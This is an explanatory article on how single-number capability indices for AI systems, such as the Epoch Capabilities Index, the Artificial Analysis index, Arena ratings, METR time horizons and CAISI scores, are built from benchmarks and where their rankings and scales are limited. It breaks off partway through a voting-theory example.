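# Single-number capability indices and the relative standing of AI systems

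## What a capability index is and the questions it is asked to answer

A capability index is one number per AI system, computed from the system's results on many tests or contests. Research organisations, companies and a US government office publish these numbers for large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Journalists quote them when a new model comes out, companies consult them before buying, and forecasters draw trend lines through them. The closest familiar measure is an IQ score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes one of the best-known indices, makes the same comparison, because it wants its index to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks rather than performance on specific skills.

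### Benchmarks, the score matrix and saturation

A capability index is built from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that evaluators give to many systems under conditions as similar as they can manage. It may consist of thirty competition math problems, or several hundred bugs in real software that the system has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

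A score matrix is a table of scores with one system in each row and one benchmark in each column. The one below comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against three American models on nine benchmarks, and the table shows five of them.

| System | CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | PortBench (software) | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) |
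|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 78% | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 60% | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 44% | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 41% | – | 87% | 90% |

One cell is empty because technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2. Another is partly estimated because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the security tasks. Larger matrices have far more empty cells, since testing costs money, old systems go out of service before new benchmarks appear, and developers like to report the tests on which their systems did well. A plain average over the filled cells would favor a system that had been tested only on easy benchmarks.

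The weakest and strongest systems are ten points apart in the mathematics column and 39 points apart in the security column. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points. The best systems answer nearly every question correctly, so a much better system could hardly score higher. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a more extreme case, in which all five systems in its results table scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had the best score on four of the six other benchmarks, came last on one of the mathematics tests with 95.0%, plus or minus 3.5 points. This result doesn't show that it is the worst of the five at mathematics.

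Scores near 0% are no more informative, because a system that only just fails can get the same score as one that is nowhere near succeeding. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which the system has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in none of the 41 tasks. The testers could distinguish it from a weaker rival only because ExploitBench also gives credit for earlier stages of an attack. With that credit included, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24%.

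A chart of progress based on one benchmark eventually goes flat, even if systems keep improving, because the benchmark saturates. Publishers then retire it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, dropped GPQA-Diamond, the science test in the table above, from its index for this reason. An index can continue after its component benchmarks are retired. Epoch AI links benchmarks of different difficulty through systems that took several of them, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can be placed on one scale even though they may have few informative tests in common.

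### The numbers in use

The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) combines benchmarks in this way. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview, and a system needs results on at least four to receive a score. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress for the general public from Epoch's data, shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Specialists use the scale too. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, fitted trends to Anthropic's own version of the ECI when it judged how fast that company's models were improving.

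The **Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index** is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 65 and overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic and Google both cite the index. Its readers include people choosing a model to buy, and Artificial Analysis warns them that the index may not apply to every use.

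**Arena ratings** come from the votes of people who compare answers on the Arena website without knowing which systems wrote them and pick the one they prefer. The site converts these votes into Elo-type ratings, like those used in chess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* says that millions of users have taken part. In the last full week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1527, and Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on both indices above, was eighth with 1502. That gap is larger than the published margins of error. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from a Chinese technology news site, notes that the votes record users' preferences and do not test absolute ability. Arena and the other indices can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because pleasing users and repairing a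 code repository are different skills.

METR publishes the **time horizon**, which measures AI capability in a unit that a layperson can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then estimates the task length at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. Task length refers to human working time, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was erratic on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Forecasters rely heavily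 on the time horizon. Globaia puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours as of April 2026, but METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, which have begun to saturate.

**CAISI's aggregate score** is a government index based on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, first developed for school and psychological testing, that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. In the May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 had the highest of the four reported scores, at 1260, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. CAISI uses the score chiefly to compare American and Chinese models, a comparison that interests policymakers. The scale is unrelated to Arena's, so a CAISI score of 1260 cannot be compared with an Arena rating of 1527, even though the numbers look similar.

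### Three questions put to one number

People use capability indices to judge which system is ahead and by how much, how fast the field is moving, and whether a given system is capable enough to do a job, fill a role in a company, or pose a level of danger that should trigger a safeguard. These questions sound alike, and people often use the same chart to answer all of them.

Which AI system leads, and by how much, is a relative question. Answering it requires comparing two systems on the same tests, and the answer can be sound even if both systems are poor or both are far better than anyone needs. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the American frontier by about eight months.

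The question of pace is how fast capability is changing. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. Measuring pace requires a scale that stays consistent as the underlying tests change, and an index that ranks today's systems well may not have one. Globaia switched its long-run chart from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index had re-scored only the newest models, so the line no longer reached back to 2023. Artificial Analysis seems to have anticipated this problem, since it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

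Whether a system is capable enough is an absolute question, so the answer does not depend on how its rivals perform. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI contains both a relative and an absolute finding. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, so the institutes put it well below the frontier. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a first foothold. They add that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the conclusion does not apply to well-guarded networks. For a defender with a small, badly kept network, the one completed attack still matters more than Kimi K3's average gap to the American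 models.

Whether a system is capable enough also depends on what it will be used for. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because its test tasks are cleaner than most real work and come mainly from a few technical fields, and its human times are for someone new to the project, not an employee who knows it well. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for law, medicine, finance and other fields. Its legal index, for example, gives knowledge of law 30% of the weight. Someone still has to decide what score is high enough to let a system draft a contract.

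### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How useful any of these answers is depends on what kind of number the index is. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the runner-up lost by an inch or by a lap. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight in kilos, has a true zero, so four kilos of flour is twice as much as two.

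Epoch presents the ECI as an interval scale, so a 10-point jump should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. This holds only if the statistical model behind the index is right. The values mean nothing by themselves, so the rise from 122 for GPT-4 to 174 for the best system does not mean that capability has increased by 43%. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1030 and GPT-5 at 1050, the same progress would come out at 5%.

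On CAISI's scale, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the scale implies that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time.

The time horizon is measured in hours, which form a ratio scale of task length but not necessarily of capability. Epoch's figures give a reason to doubt that a system that manages four-hour tasks is twice as capable as one that manages two-hour tasks. When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. The same history is a straight line in ECI points and a steepening curve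 in hours, and the data are not enough to determine which is the natural way to plot it.

An ordinal scale is enough to show which system is ahead. Measuring how far ahead it is, or how fast systems are improving, requires at least an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal differences in capability. A judgement of whether a system is capable enough for a job requires only one threshold on the scale, supported by evidence about that job, and the steps need not be equal.

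### Interactions

Using one number per system also means assuming that the better system is better everywhere, or nearly everywhere. An interaction is a departure from this assumption, in which the stronger of two systems depends on another factor.

Which of two systems is more capable may depend on the task. A sprinter beats a marathon runner over 100 metres and loses over 40 kilometres, so no single figure for "running ability" predicts both results. CAISI's July 2026 results show a similar reversal within software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairing faults in public software projects, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Both gaps exceed the reported margins of error. Some of the reversal may be due to training data,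 which can include tasks from SWE-Bench Verified because it is public, unlike PortBench.

A lead that changes in size from one test to another is weaker evidence of specialisation than a lead that reverses. GPT-5.5 is 39 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on the security test and only 9 points ahead on the science test, but scores on the science test are close to the ceiling, which leaves no room for a larger gap. Epoch does acknowledge real specialisation, warning that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain.

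Strength can also depend on the opponent. In games, debates and head-to-head votes, unlike on benchmarks, systems compete directly, and one system's style may happen to trouble a particular rival. In the clearest case, as in rock, paper, scissors, system A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Whatever numbers the three receive, the one with the highest number will regularly lose to a rival with a lower one.

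## How many test scores are turned into one number

Publishers of capability indices combine test scores in two main ways. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each system's ability from whichever tests it has taken. Neither method can represent the interactions just described, because a system keeps the same number whatever the task or opponent. The weighted average is easier to check by hand, but the statistical model handles missing scores better.

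### The weighted average

To compute a weighted average, the publisher puts every test on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies each score by the test's weight and adds up the products. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists the category scores for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, as 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. The four categories have equal weights in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, so the total should be 26.05, and the official figure is 26.0. In version 4.3, from September 2026, coding and science counted for 20% each and the other two categories for 30% each, so the same scores would give 28.1.

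The publisher makes several choices before weighting the scores, including which setting of a system to test. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scores 57 with no limit on its reasoning, 52 at its default setting and 43 at the lowest. The headline figure is 57, a level of performance that many users of the default setting will not get.

Another choice is how to score each test. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows across several business programs, gives partial credit for each objective completed but no credit if the system breaks a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule in September, Artificial Analysis reported, but completed every objective in only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only complete successes would have lowered its total on the index by about 1.3 points, even though the test makes up only 5% of the index.

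AA-Briefcase, a test built on office projects that last several weeks, compares systems' work to produce an Elo rating rather than a percentage. The Artificial Analysis methodology converts the rating by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, or 25 points out of 100. Elo ratings change as new systems are added, so Artificial Analysis freezes each system's rating on the day it enters the index.

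A test's influence depends on both its weight and how far apart the systems score on it. GPT-6 Astra stood six points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave enough detail to trace most of the gain. The last column below multiplies each change in score by the test's weight, using the current conversion for AA-Briefcase.

| Component | Weight | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Effect on the index |
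|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 8% to 49% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 10% | 39.9% to 59.1% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo points up | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 60% to 68.5% | +0.4 |
| Factual knowledge | 10% | 4 percentage points up | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 10% | 27% to 31% | +0.4 |

These six components account for nearly the whole gain. The score changes on the remaining tests must have roughly cancelled out, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on one of them, GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. A third of the gain came from a component with one of the smallest weights in the index, because GPT-5.6 Sol had so often given a wrong answer instead of saying that it did not know. Conversely, a saturated test hardly affects the order of the leading systems, however much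 weight the publisher gives it.

### Who chooses the weights, and what happens to missing scores

Artificial Analysis chooses both the tests and the weights. For its indices of professional work, it uses a list of work activities modelled on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's tasks. The resulting weights can be very different from those in its general index. AutomationBench-AA, for example, has a weight of 35% in the *Strategy & Ops Index*, seven times its weight in the general index.

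A general index has no single occupation whose tasks the publisher could count, so its weights depend much more on judgement. Artificial Analysis has changed its weights often. In January 2026 each of its four categories counted for a quarter. In June it raised the category for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, to 34% and cut the general category to 18%. In September both stood at 30%, and in October all four went back to a quarter. Each scheme is defensible, since a company that wants a system to run its back office and a physicist who wants help with derivations would reasonably choose different weights.

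Missing scores distort an average. Artificial Analysis mostly avoids this problem by running every test itself. It retries a question up to 30 times if the connection to a system fails, and withholds results spoiled by persistent failures. While a test is still pending, it sometimes publishes an estimate of the total.

This approach requires a result on every test for each system, which takes time and money. When Raschka took his data on 2 November 2026, a few days after version 5 came out, his gallery included 87 models with a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a version 5 total. He entered the rest as "N/A", even if they had a total under the previous version, because the two totals come from different tests.

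### What a new version does to the numbers

In January 2026 the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had launched version 4.0 of the index, which replaced several easy tests with harder ones.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale later in the year. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63 points but scored 51 on version 4.3 in September. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5. Between versions 4.3 and 5, half of the total weight moved to new or substantially revised tests. Both models' scores changed because the tests changed, so they don't show that Claude Opus 5 declined or that GPT-6 Astra improved.

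Scores can also depend on which models grade the answers. Many answers are too open-ended for an answer key, so other language models grade them. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three grading models with a single newer one and adopted a corrected version of a banking test. Most systems' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. On version 4.3, only three points separated the first system from the fourth, so a change of 2.7 points could alter the order of the top systems.

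These revisions usually change the scores more than the order of the systems. Artificial Analysis found that the rankings stayed largely consistent after the change of graders. Because the scores change, a score from this kind of index needs its version number next to it. Raschka's gallery stores the version and date for every total.

### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI doesn't choose a weight for each test. It uses item response theory (IRT), in which a score depends on how a system's ability compares with the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

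expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the system's ability, which becomes its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives one half when its input is zero, so a system is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

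Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A system with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its predicted score is σ(4.6 × 0.08), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(4.6 × 0.21), or 72%, on ARC-AGI.

| Ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
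|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates systems sharply if their abilities are close to 145 and hardly at all if they are far from it. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, links the slope to the mix of tasks in a benchmark. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, the score climbs gradually as systems improve. If they are all about equally hard, systems go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short stretch of the scale.

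The equation can also be used to estimate ability from scores. If a system scores 60% on both benchmarks, the WeirdML result implies an ability of about 150.5 and the ARC-AGI result about 147.3. The final estimate must lie between the two. If both scores are equally noisy, it will be closer to the ARC-AGI figure, because an error of five percentage points would shift that figure by only one ECI point, compared with about 2.6 for the WeirdML figure.

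An IRT index in effect weights benchmarks too, but the weights are estimated from the data. Benchmarks with steep curves near a system's level count most, and those far too easy or too hard for it count for little. Epoch still chooses which benchmarks to include, and if most of them test mathematics, the index will mostly measure mathematics. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The S-curve is also an assumption, and a different curve would change the distances between systems.

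### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The difficulties and slopes were given in the worked example, but in practice nobody knows them at the start. If systems score 20% on a benchmark, the benchmark may be hard or the systems may be weak, and a single column of scores is not enough to tell which.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete set would have had 6,802 scores, so they had fewer than one in five. From these they had to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, which made 255 unknowns.

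The computer fits the equation to the scores by least squares, the standard technique for fitting a line to points on a chart. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. For each filled cell, it calculates the score that the equation predicts, subtracts the real score and squares the difference. It then adjusts all the unknowns together to make the sum of these squares smaller, and repeats this until further changes no longer help. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there is little data. The calculation takes a few seconds.

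The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most systems fail nearly all the tasks in these benchmarks, so their scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Why the scale can slide and stretch, and what holds it in place

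The scores alone cannot determine the numbers on the scale, because infinitely many sets of numbers fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also changes nothing. In the example above, an ability of 150, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08 give 4.6 × 0.08 = 0.37. With 300, 290.8 and 0.04, the result is 9.2 × 0.04 = 0.37.

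Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero point and unit, which the Celsius scale set by giving fixed values to the freezing and boiling points of water. Two fixed values are enough here as well, one to set the zero point and one to set the unit. Ho and colleagues used a single benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests everyday reasoning about sentences, and fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On their scale GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, which is hard to interpret by itself.

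For the published index Epoch fixes two systems instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The conversion is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw ability − raw ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (raw ability of GPT-5 − raw ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues score the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at 2.51, a difference of 0.70. GPT-5 is 0.84 above the same Claude release. With that release as the lower anchor, o3's score converts to an ECI of about 147.

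Anchoring sets the units, but it also ties every system's score to two systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Suppose new benchmark results lead Epoch to lower its estimate of the raw gap between these two by 10%. A system at 170 would move to about 174, even if nobody had tested it again and its raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not changed. ECI scores can therefore shift between updates, as Artificial Analysis scores do between versions, though for a different reason and usually less abruptly.

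### How overlapping tests link systems that never met

The great advantage of an IRT index is that it can compare two systems with no test in common. Suppose that one system has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. The equation places the first at 140 and the second at 150. The comparison is possible because other systems took both benchmarks, and their results revealed that the two are equally difficult. (In practice Epoch would want more than one test for each system.)

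The same reasoning applies across years, because each generation of models shares some tests with the next. These shared tests fix the difficulty of newer tests relative to older ones. Comparing models several generations apart therefore depends on every overlap between them. If a benchmark that connects two generations is misleading, all later models will be misplaced relative to earlier ones.

Contamination can make a link unreliable. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the training data of later systems, those systems score higher on it than their ability warrants. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much this matters. Zhu built a separate IRT-type scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast AI prices fall once buyers take quality into account. Ten benchmarks with enough results from both before and after July 2024 linked the generations.

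These links were the weakest part of the data in two respects. Developers themselves had reported 40% of the scores on them, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. Six of the nine links that Zhu could check for signs of contamination also behaved differently for older and newer models, which is consistent with leaked questions but does not prove a leak.

Zhu then removed the six suspect benchmarks and fitted the scale again. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order, but the distances between them changed more. Under two of his three ways of handling measurement error, the contribution of rising capability to his price index fell by about half. Under the third, the change was smaller and may have been zero. A linked scale can evidently rank models very reliably but measure the distances between them much less reliably.

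### From a least-squares fit to a Bayesian one

Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one that uses the same equation. The new fit produces a range of plausible values for each unknown, with probabilities attached, rather than one best set of values. Epoch's software draws 4,000 complete versions of the scale, each with its own abilities, difficulties and slopes, and versions that agree well with the data appear more often. The published ECI is a system's average over these draws, and the 90% interval around it leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the system's values.

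In every draw, Epoch resets the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Their scores therefore show no uncertainty, although nobody knows their abilities perfectly. The intervals for other systems describe how precisely Epoch can place them relative to these two.

The new method also has a more realistic model of noise. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same way everywhere on the scale. Epoch now assumes that scores scatter most around 50% and less near the ends, where there is no room for them to scatter. It describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. The standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is

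2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. For a benchmark with σ_b = 0.1, the typical miss is 10 percentage points if the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A system that scores 45% when the equation predicted 50% has done nothing surprising. One that scores 94% when the equation predicted 99% has missed by two and a half standard deviations, and the fit will take this seriously.

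Faulty questions in a benchmark can hold even the best systems below 100%, as Ho and colleagues point out. The equation has no term for such a ceiling, so its effect has to appear elsewhere in the fit, perhaps as a gentler slope, a higher noise level or a lower estimated ability for the systems that reached it.

Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence on the index. Estimating this many noise levels is risky with little data. Zhu tried a beta distribution on his table, but the fit had no best solution, and when he gave each benchmark its own noise level, the estimates for rarely used benchmarks collapsed. He settled for a single noise level across all benchmarks. Epoch keeps the separate levels but links them through a shared prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. The estimate for a benchmark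 with only a few results then depends largely on the other benchmarks.

The entry requirement has become stricter too. The 2025 paper required a system to have results on at least four benchmarks. A system now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% shows only that the system's ability is far from the benchmark's difficulty. The index still uses all of a qualifying system's scores, including the extreme ones. If a new system were far ahead of the available benchmarks, it might not receive an ECI until someone built harder tests.

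The 90% intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains if the statistical model is correct, so they don't account for contamination, an unbalanced choice of benchmarks, or the possibility that one number is not enough to describe a system.

### A whole benchmark as a single question

For a school exam, IRT uses each pupil's right or wrong answer to each question. Epoch uses only the total score on each benchmark. Each benchmark therefore counts as one item in the fit, whether it is MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, or a mathematics test with 30.

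Ho and colleagues note that if someone splits a benchmark at random into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them as two benchmarks, the benchmark counts roughly twice, even though the systems have answered exactly the same questions. The number of tests a developer happens to publish on a subject can therefore affect the ECI as a weight would.

Totals also don't show which questions a system got right. *Position* (2025) explains that IRT, given question-by-question data, can score two systems with the same total differently if their mistakes fall on questions with different slopes. A mistake lowers the score more on a question that separates strong systems from weak ones than on a question that strong and weak systems miss almost equally often. Whether this is an improvement depends on what one means by capability. A user who will ask the system a similar mix of questions may care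 only about the share of correct answers, which the plain total measures better.

Epoch uses totals because they are often all that is available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the result for every question. These results can reveal faulty questions and help show whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or something irrelevant, such as familiarity with its answer format.

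### How far to trust IRT with few systems and many questions

Question-level data would also be difficult to use because there are few AI systems relative to the number of questions. An exam board, by contrast, may have thousands of pupils who each answer a few dozen questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, applies the method to more than 5,000 questions and 192 language models, so the slope and difficulty of each question are estimated from at most 192 right or wrong answers. The systems are also unlike a random sample of pupils, since many come from the same few developers and have similar abilities.

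Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how this affects the estimates. They used simulation because nobody knows the true abilities of real systems, so estimates of them can't be checked. They took realistic question properties and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three common IRT models. They then tested whether the estimation methods could recover the values they had put in, under 18,000 combinations of conditions.

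They compared four methods. Marginal maximum likelihood, the traditional choice in educational testing, finds the question properties that make the observed answers most probable, usually assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, as Epoch's software does. Variational inference saves time by replacing the exact probabilities with a simpler approximation. The fourth method trains a neural network with separate branches for systems and questions, a design that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposed for language models.

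Classical methods can become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that can handle the size can give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there are few systems or when their abilities don't follow a bell curve. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses IRT to pick out the most informative questions or remove bad ones. A question may look excellent only by chance in a small group of systems, and a shortened test built from such questions would have the same flaw.

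The ECI avoids the worst of this. The 2025 dataset had more systems than benchmarks, so its proportions were closer to those of a school exam, and the table is small enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo. Epoch also uses a prior in which every ability within a very wide range is equally plausible, rather than a bell curve. But these advantages depend partly on treating each benchmark as one item. Ho and colleagues would like to move to question-level data, so that splitting a benchmark in two wouldn't make it count twice. MMLU alone would then become about 16,000 items, with still only a few hundred systems to calibrate them.

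## When one number ranks systems correctly

A weighted average and an IRT index rank two systems in the same order if one system scores at least as high as the other on every test and higher on at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. The difference between the systems' weighted averages is the sum of their gaps on the individual tests, each multiplied by its weight, so the dominant system ranks higher whatever positive weights the publisher has chosen. It also ranks higher on an IRT index as long as both systems have taken the same tests, because once the difficulties and slopes are fixed, a higher score on any test can only raise the estimated ability.

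Without dominance, the order depends on the weights. Suppose that three systems take a coding test and a mathematics test.

| System | Coding | Mathematics | Total with coding at 50% | Total with coding at 60% | Total with coding at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 72 | 71.5 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | 53 | 53.5 |

A and B both beat C on both tests, so C comes last under any weights. But A is 10 points better than B at coding and 15 points worse at mathematics. If w is coding's share of the weight, A's total is 60 + 20w and B's is 75 − 5w, so A is ahead only if w is above 0.6. A buyer who cares twice as much about coding as about mathematics should choose A, and one who cares equally about both should choose B, so no single index can rank A and B correctly for both buyers.

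In CAISI's May 2026 table, shown earlier, GPT-5.5 has the best score on all five tests, so no choice of weights could put another system first. Claude Opus 4.6 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro on four of the tests but scores 92% on mathematics to DeepSeek's 97%. Mathematics would need more than 70% of the total weight for DeepSeek V4 Pro to move ahead, if the other four tests shared the rest equally. That order is therefore almost as safe as one based on dominance. The order of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in software engineering is much less safe, because each clearly leads on one of the two tests.

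Small changes in the weights matter most when the totals are close. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out. If a leader scores 10 points higher than its rival in one category and 10 points lower in another, moving 5% of the total weight from the first category to the second erases a one-point lead. Artificial Analysis moved more than 5% of the total weight between its categories three times from June to October 2026.

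### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Elections raise the same difficulty, because voters disagree about the candidates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat each test as a voter and each AI system as a candidate. Dominance then corresponds to the Pareto condition in voting theory, which requires that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate finishes ahead.

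The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet this condition together with three others that sound just as reasonable. These require that no single voter dictates the result, that the method works for every possible set of rankings, and that the order of two candidates does not depend on who else is running. Leaderboards that use only the systems' ranks on each test usually violate the last condition. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, ranks systems by how often they outrank the others. An example from Zhang and Hardt, with the names changed, shows how this method can go wrong on nine tests.

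| Number of tests | Order of X, Y and Z | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

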